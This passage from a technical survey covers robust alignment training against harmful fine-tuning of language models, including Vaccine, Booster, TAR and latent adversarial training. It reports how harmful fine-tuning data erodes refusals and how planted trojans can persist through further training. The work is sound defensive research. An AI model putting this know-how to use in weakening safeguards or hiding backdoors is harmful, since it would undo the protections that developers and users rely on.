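With $\rho=2.3$ and $D=5$, up to 21% of the answers could turn harmful, whereas a per-prompt radius of 2.3 would have prevented any from doing so. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) show in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the worst case for an all-or-nothing loss like this one is greedy. It moves the points nearest the boundary across first, until the budget runs out, and leaves the others where they are.

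Their general result is also convenient for training. When a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of $N$ points, there is one that moves each point to a single new place, apart from at most one point that it splits between two. A search over $N$ displaced representations therefore loses very little. The price bound from the previous section carries over as well. If the perturbations have a mean squared length of at most $\rho^2$, averaging that bound over the prompts gives, for any price $\gamma\ge0$,

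$$\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(\epsilon_i)\ \le\ \gamma\rho^2+\frac1N\sum_i\max_u\big\{\ell_i(u)-\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2\big\}$$

Gao and Kleywegt prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the right-hand side with the best multiplier equals the worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball. If a provider computes the bound with one common multiplier, the same bound therefore holds for the whole Wasserstein ball, not just the smaller per-prompt set.

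The drift inequality runs in only one direction, so a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee small drift. Suppose two harmful prompts have representations 10 apart and fine-tuning swaps them. Each has drifted by 10, but the collection of representations is unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance is zero. If one prompt's safe answer gives a crisis line number and the other's warns about the law, both prompts now get the wrong answer. The remedy is to treat each point as a representation paired with its safe answer, and to forbid transport plans that change the answer. When all the safe answers differ, only one plan remains and the distance equals the root-mean-square drift.

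### Reweighting examples already seen

Divergences compare probabilities and ignore distance altogether. For a distribution $Q$ that gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$, where the original gave it $\hat p_i$, the general form is

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P)=\sum_i\hat p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

for a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/\hat p_i)$.

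A KL ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P$ of $N$ prompts contains only reweightings of those prompts. Putting all the weight evenly on half of them gives a divergence of $\log2\approx0.69$. With 100 prompts, the largest possible divergence is $\log100\approx4.61$, reached by putting all the weight on one prompt, so a ball of radius 4.61 contains every possible mix of the 100. But if fine-tuning moves each representation by a thousandth of a unit, the new distribution lies outside the ball at any radius, because it gives positive probability to points where $\hat P$ gives none, which makes the divergence infinite.

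The same problem arises for continuous distributions, which give each point a probability of zero. Under the formula above, a distribution in the ball must put all its probability on the sample points. Some works use the opposite order, $\sum_i\hat p_i\log(\hat p_i/q_i)$, which is finite only if every sample point keeps some probability. A continuous distribution meets neither condition, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around a finite sample contains it with probability zero, however large the sample. There are so many possible prompts that a continuous distribution is the natural way to describe their representations, and a KL ball can't represent where fine-tuning moves them.

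The opposite order of the divergence, also called Burg entropy, does let some probability reach new representations. Moving a share $s$ uses $-\log(1-s)$ of the radius, wherever it goes. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case can move 9.5% of the prompts to the most harmful representation that exists, however remote, but then the other 90.5% can't move at all. Real drift moves nearly all the prompts a limited distance, which is close to the reverse.

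Divergence balls suit a change in the mix of prompts, like the one in the earlier example with models A and B. They take little compute because the inner maximum needs only the losses on existing examples, and for KL it has a closed-form solution. Either kind of set can also surround preference data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists a robust version of DPO (a way to train a model directly on people's choices between answers) that uses a Wasserstein or KL set. This protects against a change in the preferences, which is a different risk from later fine-tuning.

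A provider with labelled categories of harm can instead use mixtures of named groups:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\text{groups}}=\Big\{\textstyle\sum_g q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_gq_g=1\Big\}$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst case is always the worst group. If requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm have average losses of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the worst-case loss is 0.60 even if self-harm makes up 1% of the data. The set excludes any change inside a group. Ninety self-harm prompts with a loss of zero and ten with a loss of 6 also average 0.60, and no mixture can single out those ten. Nor can it move a representation, so its place is in deciding which alignment examples to weight more heavily.

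### The worst case each set produces

Gao and Kleywegt compared the two families on an inventory problem. A shop orders stock before it knows demand, which lies between 0 and 100 units, and pays equally for each unit too many or too few. They generated 50 or 500 observations and set each radius so that the set contained the true distribution with more than 95% probability. With demand centred on 50, the Wasserstein worst case had two humps, for high and low demand, with smooth tails. The Burg-entropy worst case had a large spike at exactly 100, which was larger still with only 50 observations. The spike appeared there only because 100 was the upper limit of the range they allowed, and a set that ignores distance lets probability move to the worst point available.

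They make a related point about KL divergence with photographs, each described by how many pixels have each shade of grey. The observed image was a low-contrast copy of the true one. The true image had a KL divergence of 5.05 from the copy, while a pathological image too dark to show much detail had only 2.33, so any KL ball around the copy large enough to contain the true image also contained the dark one. By Wasserstein distance the true image was closer, at 30.7 against 84.0, because each pixel's shade had changed only slightly.

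Wasserstein sets do better on both tests, and drift looks more like a small change of shade than a reweighting. But shades and stock levels lie on a line, where every intermediate value is meaningful. Between two representations there may be vectors that no text produces, and a Wasserstein ball includes distributions that put weight on them, so its worst case for a language model could be as artificial as the spike at 100.

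### Which movements count

All the distances so far treat every direction alike. A more general length is

$$\lVert\epsilon\rVert_M=\sqrt{\epsilon^\top M\epsilon}$$

where the matrix $M$ sets the charge for movement in each direction, and the identity matrix gives the ordinary length. It is tempting to charge only for directions that affect refusal. Suppose a shift has a component of 3 along such a direction and 4 at right angles to it. Its ordinary length is 5, but its charged length is 3, so it fits a radius of 3. The trouble is that the set then also contains a shift with 3 along the refusal direction and 4,000 at right angles, and a network that receives such a vector may output anything.

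Perturbing only along the refusal direction avoids this and makes the search much easier. But it leaves out the original shift, so the guarantee holds only if the loss ignores the other component. Any direction found in advance may also be the wrong one later. In the Qwen3-8B runs described earlier, safety fell most after movement along the directions associated with harmful training had slowed.

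A compromise is to use trial fine-tuning runs to choose how heavily to weight movement in each direction. If the shifts in those runs reach 10 along one direction and only 1 along another, a round ball that contains them needs a radius of at least 10, so it also includes shifts of 10 along the second direction. Weighting each unit of movement in that direction ten times as heavily removes the excess. With 4,096 coordinates, a full weighting matrix $M$ has over 8 million separate entries, so a provider would need a simplified form. The provider would also be assuming that later customers' shifts have the same proportions as those in the trials.

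The choice between one layer and all layers raises a different difficulty. Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, measures the drift of a vision-and-language model during fine-tuning for robot control. At each layer the method records the mean and variance of every coordinate over 3,000 examples, which takes about five minutes on one GPU, and compares them with the values during fine-tuning:

$$\frac{1}{d_l}\lVert\mu'_l-\mu_l\rVert^2+\frac{1}{d_l}\lVert\sigma'_l-\sigma_l\rVert^2$$

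Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the means and standard deviations at layer $l$, a prime marks the values during fine-tuning, and $d_l$ is the number of coordinates. Apart from the division by $d_l$ and a small constant for numerical stability, this is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two bell curves fitted to the data. Singh sums it over all 26 layers and uses the result to correct the fine-tuning, so that the robot training doesn't erase what the model knew about images.

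The fitted distance can't show that a shift lies inside the ambiguity set, because it is only a lower bound on the true Wasserstein distance at a layer (once the division by $d_l$ is undone). It can be zero even when the true distance is large, since different distributions can have the same means and variances. Root-mean-square drift is an upper bound on the true distance, so it can show that a shift lies inside the set.

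Summing over layers also counts the same change repeatedly. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 at layer 1 and 26 layers pass it on unchanged, the squared drifts sum to 26, although that one vector, with squared length 1, causes all of the drift. The repeated counting is harmless when the aim is to hold the representations in place, but a provider choosing $\rho$ would do better to limit either the added vectors across all layers or, if no later layer changes, the drift at one layer.

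### A set that moves with the model

All the sets above can be defined around the data before training starts. The shift that fine-tuning causes can't be known that early, because it depends on the model that training produces. For example, if a model has a single weight $u$ and the customer's data have the loss $(u-3)^2$, the first step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.2 from $u=2$, but by 0.8 from $u=-1$. If both starting points were equally safe, the provider would much prefer the first, but a radius fixed in advance would be the same for both.

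Measured drift depends on the starting model. Huang and colleagues found that harmful data caused more drift in an ordinarily aligned model than in one that had not been aligned. In their survey, Huang and colleagues report that drift was smaller after Vaccine training. It is encouraging that robust training reduced the shift it was meant to withstand, but the method does not guarantee this, and another robust method could increase the shift.

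None of this undermines the guarantee itself. Once the alignment stage ends, the weights are fixed, and a provider can ask whether the shifts from that model lie within $\rho$. What fails is the classical recipe for choosing the set. The decision-dependent version lets the set vary with the weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(w)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(w;z)\big]$$

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, Luo and Mehrotra (2018) reformulate problems whose ambiguity set depends on the decision so that a solver can handle them. They do this for five kinds of set, including Wasserstein and divergence balls. Their main results assume a finite list of possible outcomes that doesn't depend on the decision, but here the outcomes are hidden representations, which depend on the weights being chosen. Some of the reformulated problems are also non-convex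 and need global optimization, which isn't practical with billions of weights. They cite a proof that a related robust problem is NP-hard even when all its components are linear.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) studies a less ambitious target. In its setting, a lender's scoring rule leads applicants to change their behaviour, so both the centre and the radius of the Wasserstein ball depend on the rule. The lender deploys a rule, observes the response, retrains against the worst case around that response, and repeats. This procedure can settle on a stable point, a model that is optimal for the shift it causes. The analogue for alignment would be to align a model, run trial fine-tuning, measure the drift, and align again with a new radius until the drift stops changing.

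A stable point need not be the best model. Suppose one number $w$ describes the aligned model, its worst-case loss at radius $\rho$ is $(w-1)^2+\rho$, and fine-tuning shifts it by $0.4w$. Retraining with $\rho$ fixed at the measured shift always returns $w=1$, where the loss is 0.40. A provider who accounted for how the shift depends on $w$ would minimize $(w-1)^2+0.4w$ and choose $w=0.8$, where the loss is 0.36. Repeated retraining never finds this model because it ignores how much a different model would have shifted.

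Wang and colleagues prove that the distance between the two solutions is at most $2\varepsilon L/m$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model, $L$ measures how steeply the robust loss changes with the data, and $m$ measures how strongly the objective curves upward in the model's parameters. They also prove that the procedure converges if the sensitivity is low enough. Both results require an objective that curves upward everywhere, as it does for a logistic scoring rule with a penalty on large weights. A language model's alignment loss does not, so for alignment the theory describes what could go wrong with repeated retraining but does not guarantee convergence or give a bound.

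### Simulated fine-tuning inside the set

Another approach drops the geometric ball and generates the set by fine-tuning. If $\mathcal A$ is a list of possible runs, each with its own data, optimizer and length, and $A(w)$ denotes the weights after run $A$, the provider would solve

$$\min_w\ \max_{A\in\mathcal A}\ \bar\ell\big(A(w)\big)$$

The set contains only shifts that training can cause, and it changes with $w$ automatically. It leaves out the shifts caused by runs that are not on the list.

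Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the shortest possible run. Let $H(w)$ be the harmful loss, the average loss on pairs of a harmful prompt and a harmful answer, which falls as a model learns to give such answers. Their objective is

$$\min_w\ \bar\ell(w)+\lambda\left[H(w)-H\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla H(w)}{\lVert\nabla H(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The inner expression takes one step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest. The bracket is the reduction in harmful loss from that step, and training makes it small so that a later attacker's first steps achieve little. The method needs three gradient computations per training step. Alignment took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment and 1.06 for *Vaccine*.

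Booster cut the harmful score of Llama2-7B from 33.7% to 8.3% when the fine-tuning data were 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful. The protection weakened as the real run moved further from the simulated step. The score was 25.5% with 20% harmful data, and 50.9% with 2,500 examples at the original 10%, against 75.3% after ordinary alignment. A longer simulated step didn't help. Huang and colleagues got their best result with $\alpha=0.01$, and much larger steps pushed the score above 70%. When AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, replaced the film reviews, the score fell only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Those runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, so either the longer training or the different data could explain the poor result.

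Booster's simulated step also uses only harmful data, so its objective leaves out fine-tuning on clean data. That seemed justified in the film-review experiments, where clean data hardly affected safety, but Qi and colleagues found that clean Alpaca data made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. A small improvement in harmful loss doesn't put an upper limit on the alignment loss either, so the objective doesn't supply the $\tau$ that the guarantee needs.

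Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate whole attacks of 64 steps. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(w))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures the loss of safety after an attack and $L_{\text{retain}}$ the loss of general ability. The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to be crucial. When they trained the model to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, that loss exploded during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then dropped back. Rewarding maximal uncertainty in the model's predictions eventually kept the attack from working at every step.

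TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Averaged over the attacks, the model answered 35.2% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology correctly, compared with 70.5% without a defence and 25% by guessing. Its score on unrelated knowledge fell sharply, from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR helped much less with refusals, as jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after the attacks instead of 72.5%. It was also less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and attacks that used some learning rates outside its training range. Huang and colleagues mention later work in which it failed against certain other attacks.

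TAR averages the safety loss over simulated attacks, whereas robust optimization takes the maximum. If nine simulated attacks leave a safety loss of 0.1 and the tenth leaves 3, the average is 0.39, and training may still produce a model that the tenth attack breaks completely. Replacing the average with a maximum would fix this for the simulated attacks but do nothing about attacks that nobody simulated.

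Both methods recompute the simulated attack as the weights change, but they treat the attack's change to the weights as a constant when calculating the gradient, because the exact derivative takes too much computation. The same omission separates a stable point from the best model in the work of Wang and colleagues. At best, such training finds a model that performs well against the attack it induces, though a different model might have induced a weaker one.

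A provider could combine simulation with geometry by placing a small ball around each simulated shift. The set would then cover any real run that ended up close enough to a simulated one. The closest match in these experiments is Booster combined with *Vaccine*'s perturbations, which lowered the average harmful score over five dataset sizes from 45.1% to 41.2%. A diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into realistic samples) could be another source of realistic shifts. Wen and colleagues search for the worst case among the distributions that such a model can produce while still fitting the original data. They used this method to forecast the workload of language-model servers, where it outperformed the standard robust methods. A generator trained on drift vectors from trial runs might produce realistic shifts for alignment, but it would learn only the kinds of drift that those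 runs contained.

### Coverage and cost

| Ambiguity set | Shifts it covers | Shifts it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around each representation | Any movement of at most ρ for every prompt | Any shift that moves even one prompt further | About twice ordinary training for an approximate search; the exact maximum is intractable |
| Wasserstein ball | Any movement with a root mean square of at most ρ, including a few large ones | Large movements of most prompts | Similar search, with a charge for distance; a valid bound needs a smooth loss |
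| KL ball | New weights on prompts already in the sample | Every movement of a representation, however small | Low; uses losses already computed |
| Mixtures of named groups | Any change in the proportions of the groups | Changes within a group and all movement | Low, but needs group labels |
| One simulated harmful step | The start of a harmful run like the one simulated | Long runs and damage from benign data | About 3.4 times the training time of ordinary alignment |
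| Simulated attacks of 64 steps | Attacks on the list, if training takes their maximum and not their average | Attacks unlike those on the list | A complete short fine-tuning run for each simulated attack, and a marked loss of general ability |

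## Training against the worst perturbation of hidden layers

After a provider chooses a ball of radius $\rho$ around the hidden representations, training has to search the ball for a vector that raises the alignment loss, then adjust the weights so that this vector raises the loss less. Most of the methods below differ in how they approximate the search. The numerical examples are invented, and derivations without a named source are original.

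### One training step of Vaccine

Let $h_l$ be the output of the attention module in layer $l$. Vaccine, the method of Huang and colleagues, repeats five operations until training ends:

1. Draw a batch of harmful prompts with their safe answers.
2. Run the model forward on the batch to get the alignment loss $\ell$, then backward to get the gradient of the loss at each layer's output, $g_l = \partial\ell/\partial h_l$.
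3. Scale the gradients so that their combined length is $\rho$:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert g_L\rVert^2}}$$

4. Run the model forward again on the same batch, adding $\epsilon_l$ to the output of layer $l$ as soon as the layer has produced it.
5. Run backward through this perturbed model to get the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, update the weights, and discard the perturbation.

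Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 0.03 and 0.04. Their combined length is 0.05, so with $\rho=2$ the perturbations have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the layer where the loss is steeper gets the larger perturbation.

The update in the last operation treats the perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the weights. This would be correct if the search were exact. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the inner problem has a single peak, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. An inexact search makes the gradient slightly wrong, and their convergence theorem includes an error term for this that more training doesn't remove.

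Huang and colleagues train a LoRA adapter during alignment, merge it into the weights, and then train a new adapter for the customer's fine-tuning run. When both stages shared one adapter, the harmful score after fine-tuning on film reviews was 55.2%, compared with 48.9% with separate adapters, though the shared adapter did slightly better on school mathematics.

### Deriving the perturbation

The formula for $\epsilon_l$ comes from a first-order expansion of the loss. Join the perturbations of all layers into one long vector $\epsilon$, and the gradients into one long vector $g$. For small perturbations,

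$$\ell(\epsilon)\ \approx\ \ell(0)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\epsilon_l^\top g_l\ =\ \ell(0)+\epsilon^\top g$$

Only the last term depends on $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it satisfies

$$\epsilon^\top g\ \le\ \lVert\epsilon\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\ \le\ \rho\,\lVert g\rVert$$

and it reaches this limit when $\epsilon$ points along $g$ and has length $\rho$. That vector is $\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, whose part at layer $l$ is the formula above. In the two-layer example, the expansion predicts that the loss will rise by $2\times0.05=0.10$.

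To first order, then, Vaccine minimizes $\ell(0)+\rho\lVert g\rVert$, which is the ordinary alignment loss plus a penalty on its slope. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, give the corresponding result for a whole Wasserstein ball, in a study of image classifiers. If the loss can't change faster than some fixed rate, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $\delta$ is

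$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta)$$

For the Wasserstein-2 distance, $\Upsilon$ is the root-mean-square length of the individual examples' gradients. If every example has its own limit instead, $\Upsilon$ is the average length of those gradients. The term $o(\delta)$ shrinks faster than $\delta$, so the formula is reliable for small radii but is not guaranteed to hold for large ones.

The theorem also shows which ambiguity set Vaccine approximates. Vaccine spreads a perturbation of total length $\rho$ over a batch of $B$ prompts, so the root-mean-square shift per prompt is $\rho/\sqrt B$. Each prompt's shift is proportional to its gradient, which is exactly the allocation Bai and colleagues derive for the Wasserstein-2 ball. Taken literally, this means the algorithm protects, to first order, against a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho/\sqrt B$ around the batch. With $\rho=2$, the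 radius is 0.89 for batches of five and 0.63 for batches of ten, so two experiments with the same $\rho$ can train against shifts of quite different sizes.

The allocation can be very uneven. If four prompts have gradients of length 0.1 and a fifth has one of length 1.0, then with $\rho=2$ the fifth gets a perturbation of length 1.96 and the others get about 0.20 each. Prompts with well-learned safe answers tend to have small gradients, so training hardly tests them. Bai and colleagues point out that an attack meant to cause as many errors as possible should leave misclassified images alone and use its budget on images that the network still gets right, and that the usual loss is a poor guide for allocating that budget. Similarly, in alignment, a prompt whose answer is already unsafe can take up most of the budget, although raising its loss further adds no new harm.

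### The 2024 results

Huang and colleagues compared Vaccine with ordinary alignment in the film-review experiment described earlier, which fine-tunes Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples. The alignment pairs and harmful examples both come from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. They measured the harmful score on 500 unseen prompts.

| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Reduction in points |
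|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 7.6 |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 7.0 |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 3.4 |
| Average | 53.2% | 46.4% | 6.8 |

Average fine-tune accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 94.4% after ordinary alignment. The protection is real but modest, and it nearly disappears when a fifth of the data is harmful. With 500 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The paper reports one figure per setting without error bars, so the gain of 3.4 points could easily be noise, though the gain of 9.8 points probably isn't.

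Protection was also weak on school mathematics, where the fine-tuning runs were longer and used more data. The harmful score fell only from 68.4% to 65.0%, compared with 52.6% to 41.6% on news classification. We would expect this if longer runs move the representations outside the region that training covered, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

To test how much of the benefit comes from following the gradient, Huang and colleagues replaced the perturbation with random Gaussian noise. With noise of variance 0.005, the harmful score was 56.0% and task accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 49.0% and 93.6% for the gradient method with $\rho=2$. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6%, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a task with two possible labels, so the model had stopped working.

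They also compared Vaccine with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights during the customer's own run. It kept the harmful score at 50.6% whatever the share of harmful data, which was lower than Vaccine's score when that share was 20%. At that share, however, its accuracy fell to 80.6%, compared with 95.0% for Vaccine.

Vaccine takes 0.73 seconds per training step on one A100 GPU, compared with 0.37 for ordinary alignment, but uses only about 0.1 GB more memory. The 50 epochs of alignment, or 20,000 steps, take about four hours instead of two. The provider also has to find a good $\rho$, and Li and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the defence fail or destabilise training.

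### What a single gradient step misses

Vaccine trains on the loss at a single vector in the ball. That loss may be well below the worst case, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss. Akram and colleagues (2026) use the same one-step perturbation and call it "a worst-case shift of bounded size", which is true of the linear approximation but not necessarily of the network.

A curved loss in one dimension shows the gap. Let

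$$\ell(s)=0.25+0.15\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the size of the shift along a single direction. At $s=0$ the loss is 0.25 and its slope is about 0.24, so the gradient points towards positive $s$. With $\rho=2$, the method jumps straight to $s=2$, where the sine has returned to zero and the loss is again 0.25. The true maximum is 0.40, at $s=1$. The step has gone over the top of the hill and down the other side, and the perturbed loss gives training no sign that a hill exists.

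The linear prediction is no more reliable as an estimate. In this example it gives $0.25+2\times0.24\approx0.72$, which is too high, but it can also be too low. Suppose the model chooses between one safe and one unsafe answer, and the safe one leads by a margin $m$, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At $m=5$ the loss is 0.007. A shift of 2 that cuts the margin to 3 raises the loss to 0.049, but the linear prediction is 0.020. A shift of 5 that cuts the margin to 0 makes the two answers equally likely and raises the loss to 0.69, but the linear prediction is 0.04.

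The scaling formula makes the problem worse after successful alignment, when gradients are small. It scales even a tiny gradient up to the full length $\rho$, so the method takes a long step based on a gradient measured where the loss is nearly flat.

Several short steps would do better on the sine curve, where two uphill steps of 0.5 reach the peak exactly. Projected gradient descent (here used to climb) works this way. It takes a step, recomputes the gradient, and shrinks the perturbation back to the allowed length whenever it grows too long. It still finds only peaks it can reach by moving uphill. In the earlier example, where the loss jumps to 3 once $s$ falls below −1, every short step from zero leads away from the jump.

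A stronger search is still worth running after training, from many random starting points and on prompts not used in training. The guarantee is false if the search finds vectors inside the ball whose average loss exceeds the claimed limit $\tau$, but if it finds none, the limit may hold or the search may have been too weak.

### What a certificate would take

A genuine upper bound is possible with the method of Sinha and colleagues introduced earlier, which charges a perturbation a price $\gamma$ for its squared length instead of capping it. With the radius written as in the rest of this discussion, their theorem says that with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all weights, radii and prices at once,

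$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(w;z)\big]\ \le\ \gamma\rho^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_u\big\{\ell(w;z_i+u)-\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2\big\}+\text{error}_N(t)$$

Here $P$ is the population the $N$ examples come from, and $\text{error}_N(t)$ is the sampling error discussed earlier. In the original bound, the examples are inputs such as images. To apply the bound to hidden representations, the provider would freeze the aligned model, treat its representations at one layer as the inputs, and treat the layers above as the network.

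The price makes the search tractable because it bends the objective downwards. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which is a limit on its curvature. Along any line, the second derivative of the expression in braces is then at most $L-2\gamma$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds $L/2$ this is negative everywhere, so there is one peak and gradient ascent will find it. (Sinha and colleagues give the condition as $\gamma\ge L$, because they allow for costs that curve less than the squared distance.)

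$L$ is about 0.37 for the sine curve, so a multiplier of 0.2 is enough. The maximum in braces is then 0.307, at $s\approx0.45$, and the bound is $0.307+0.2\rho^2$.

| Radius ρ | Loss after one gradient step | True worst-case loss | Certified upper bound with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.11 |

The bound is exact at the radius the penalized search reaches, as Sinha and colleagues prove in general, but it becomes loose at larger radii. A smaller penalty $\gamma$ would tighten it there, and at $\gamma=0$ the bound would be exactly 0.40. But the search would then have to maximize the original loss, with all its local maxima, and the provider would have no assurance that it had found the highest one.

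These conditions are hard to meet even for small networks. For a classifier of handwritten digits with smooth activations, Sinha and colleagues chose a penalty on perturbation size that gave the search objective a single peak for 98% of the training images, leaving the other 2% without that assurance. Each search took 15 gradient steps, and training took five to ten times as long as usual. The resulting certificate stayed close to the worst loss they could find when the perturbation radius was near the one reached in training. For small penalties, which correspond to large perturbations, they describe their method as a heuristic like the competing methods, and it performed worse than those methods.

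For a language model, the provider would need a single value of $L$ for all the layers above the perturbed one combined. If any of those layers contains a ReLU, no finite $L$ exists, because the ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Llama2 uses a smooth activation, but OPT-2.7B, another model in the Vaccine experiments, uses ReLUs.

Attention is also a problem because it multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input, so its slope grows with the input's norm. The normalization before attention limits this norm, but it divides by the vector's norm, so the normalization itself is very steep for small vectors.

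Depth is worse still, because bounds on single layers compound. Suppose each layer stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most $K$ and has curvature of at most $c$. Applying the chain rule repeatedly to $m$ such layers gives

$$L\ \le\ c\,K^{m-1}\big(1+K+\dots+K^{m-1}\big)$$

With 12 layers, $c=0.1$ and the output layer left out, this limit on $L$ is 1.2 if no layer stretches anything ($K=1$), so $\gamma$ must exceed 0.6. With $\rho=2$, the certificate then exceeds the unperturbed loss by at least 2.4, so it can't rule out a probability of only 9% for the safe answer. If $K=1.5$, the limit on $L$ is about 2,200 and the certificate exceeds the unperturbed loss by more than 4,400.

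The true curvature is surely far below such products, because the layers don't all stretch the same direction by the maximum. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training example. A text of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token has 409,600 coordinates at one layer, which is too many to write out the full matrix of second derivatives. Repeated gradient computations can still estimate the largest curvature, but only at one point, and the certificate requires a limit everywhere the search might go. Perturbing a layer near the top leaves fewer layers to bound but, as explained earlier, a single late vector has more drift to cover and misses changes in the layers above it.

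### Perturbing only some layers

Targeted Vaccine, or T-Vaccine, keeps the one-step search but applies it to only some layers. At regular intervals, Liu and colleagues compute the gradient at each layer on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers. They turn the lengths of these gradients into sampling probabilities and draw a few layers, eight by default, for each training step. They perturb and update only those layers.

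On Llama2-7B with the film-review task, the harmful score averaged 39.5% after ordinary alignment, 28.0% with Vaccine and 19.8% with T-Vaccine across five runs with between 0% and 40% harmful data. Fine-tune accuracy was 94.4%, 91.6% and 92.0%, respectively. At 40% harmful data, T-Vaccine's harmful score was still 48.3%. Peak memory fell from 34.3 GB to 23.5 GB, which brings aligning a model of this size within reach of a consumer graphics card.

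These scores aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. After ordinary alignment and clean fine-tuning, the harmful score was 1.0% in the new experiments and 48.6% in the original ones. Liu and colleagues used an enriched version of the alignment data, which may explain much of the difference. T-Vaccine's benefit also depends on the model. It cut the harmful score from 68.3% to 25.6% on Gemma-2-2B, but made almost no difference on Qwen2-7B, where the score with ordinary alignment was already 2.6%.

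The T-Vaccine paper's explanation is that perturbing layers irrelevant to safety does harm. But T-Vaccine may also work better partly because it perturbs the chosen layers harder. It spreads the same total length $\rho$ over eight layers instead of 32, so with an even split each perturbation is twice as long. If this were the only reason, protection should weaken as more layers are sampled, but the harmful score was 15.0% with eight layers and 14.2% with 17.

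T-Vaccine also uses 200 harmful examples to select layers, whereas Vaccine uses none. Sampling layers makes a guarantee harder to obtain, because no single training step includes a shift spread over all 32 layers, which is what full fine-tuning produces.

### Searching longer at one layer

Latent adversarial training instead searches longer for a perturbation in a single place. Casper and colleagues find the perturbation with projected gradient descent and add it to the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads and adds to. Huang and colleagues describe the method as solving the same optimization problem as Vaccine, but at a different time. Vaccine prepares a model before an attack, whereas latent adversarial training removes bad behaviour that is already there. Huang and colleagues left open whether the longer search is worth the extra computation. With ten search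 steps, each update needs 11 forward and backward passes instead of two, which would turn Vaccine's four hours into more than 20.

Casper and colleagues wanted to address failures that developers don't know about, such as trojans, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger. They were not trying to protect models from later fine-tuning. In the language-model experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans. They then trained it further on desirable examples only, perturbing either the token embeddings or the fourth of its 32 layers.

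With BeaverTails data, perturbing the fourth layer gave the better trade-off between forgetting harmful text and keeping good answers likely. The same eight trojans, however, were easier to remove by perturbing the fourth layer on one dataset and the embeddings on the other. In some configurations, training on clean data with any of the perturbation methods entrenched a trojan further. A stronger search over a well-defined ball of perturbations can therefore leave a model more vulnerable to something outside that ball.

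They also tried measuring each coordinate relative to its usual range, an idea from the choice of ambiguity set, but it made no clear difference. They found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and saw no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

Despite its name, layer-wise adversarial patch training uses random noise instead of searching for the worst perturbation. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) first look for layers where random noise turns a safe answer into an unsafe one. They then train the model for 20 steps to give its original answer with noise added at those layers. Finally, they average the new weights with the old ones, choosing the mix so that accuracy on a common-sense test falls by no more than 0.05.

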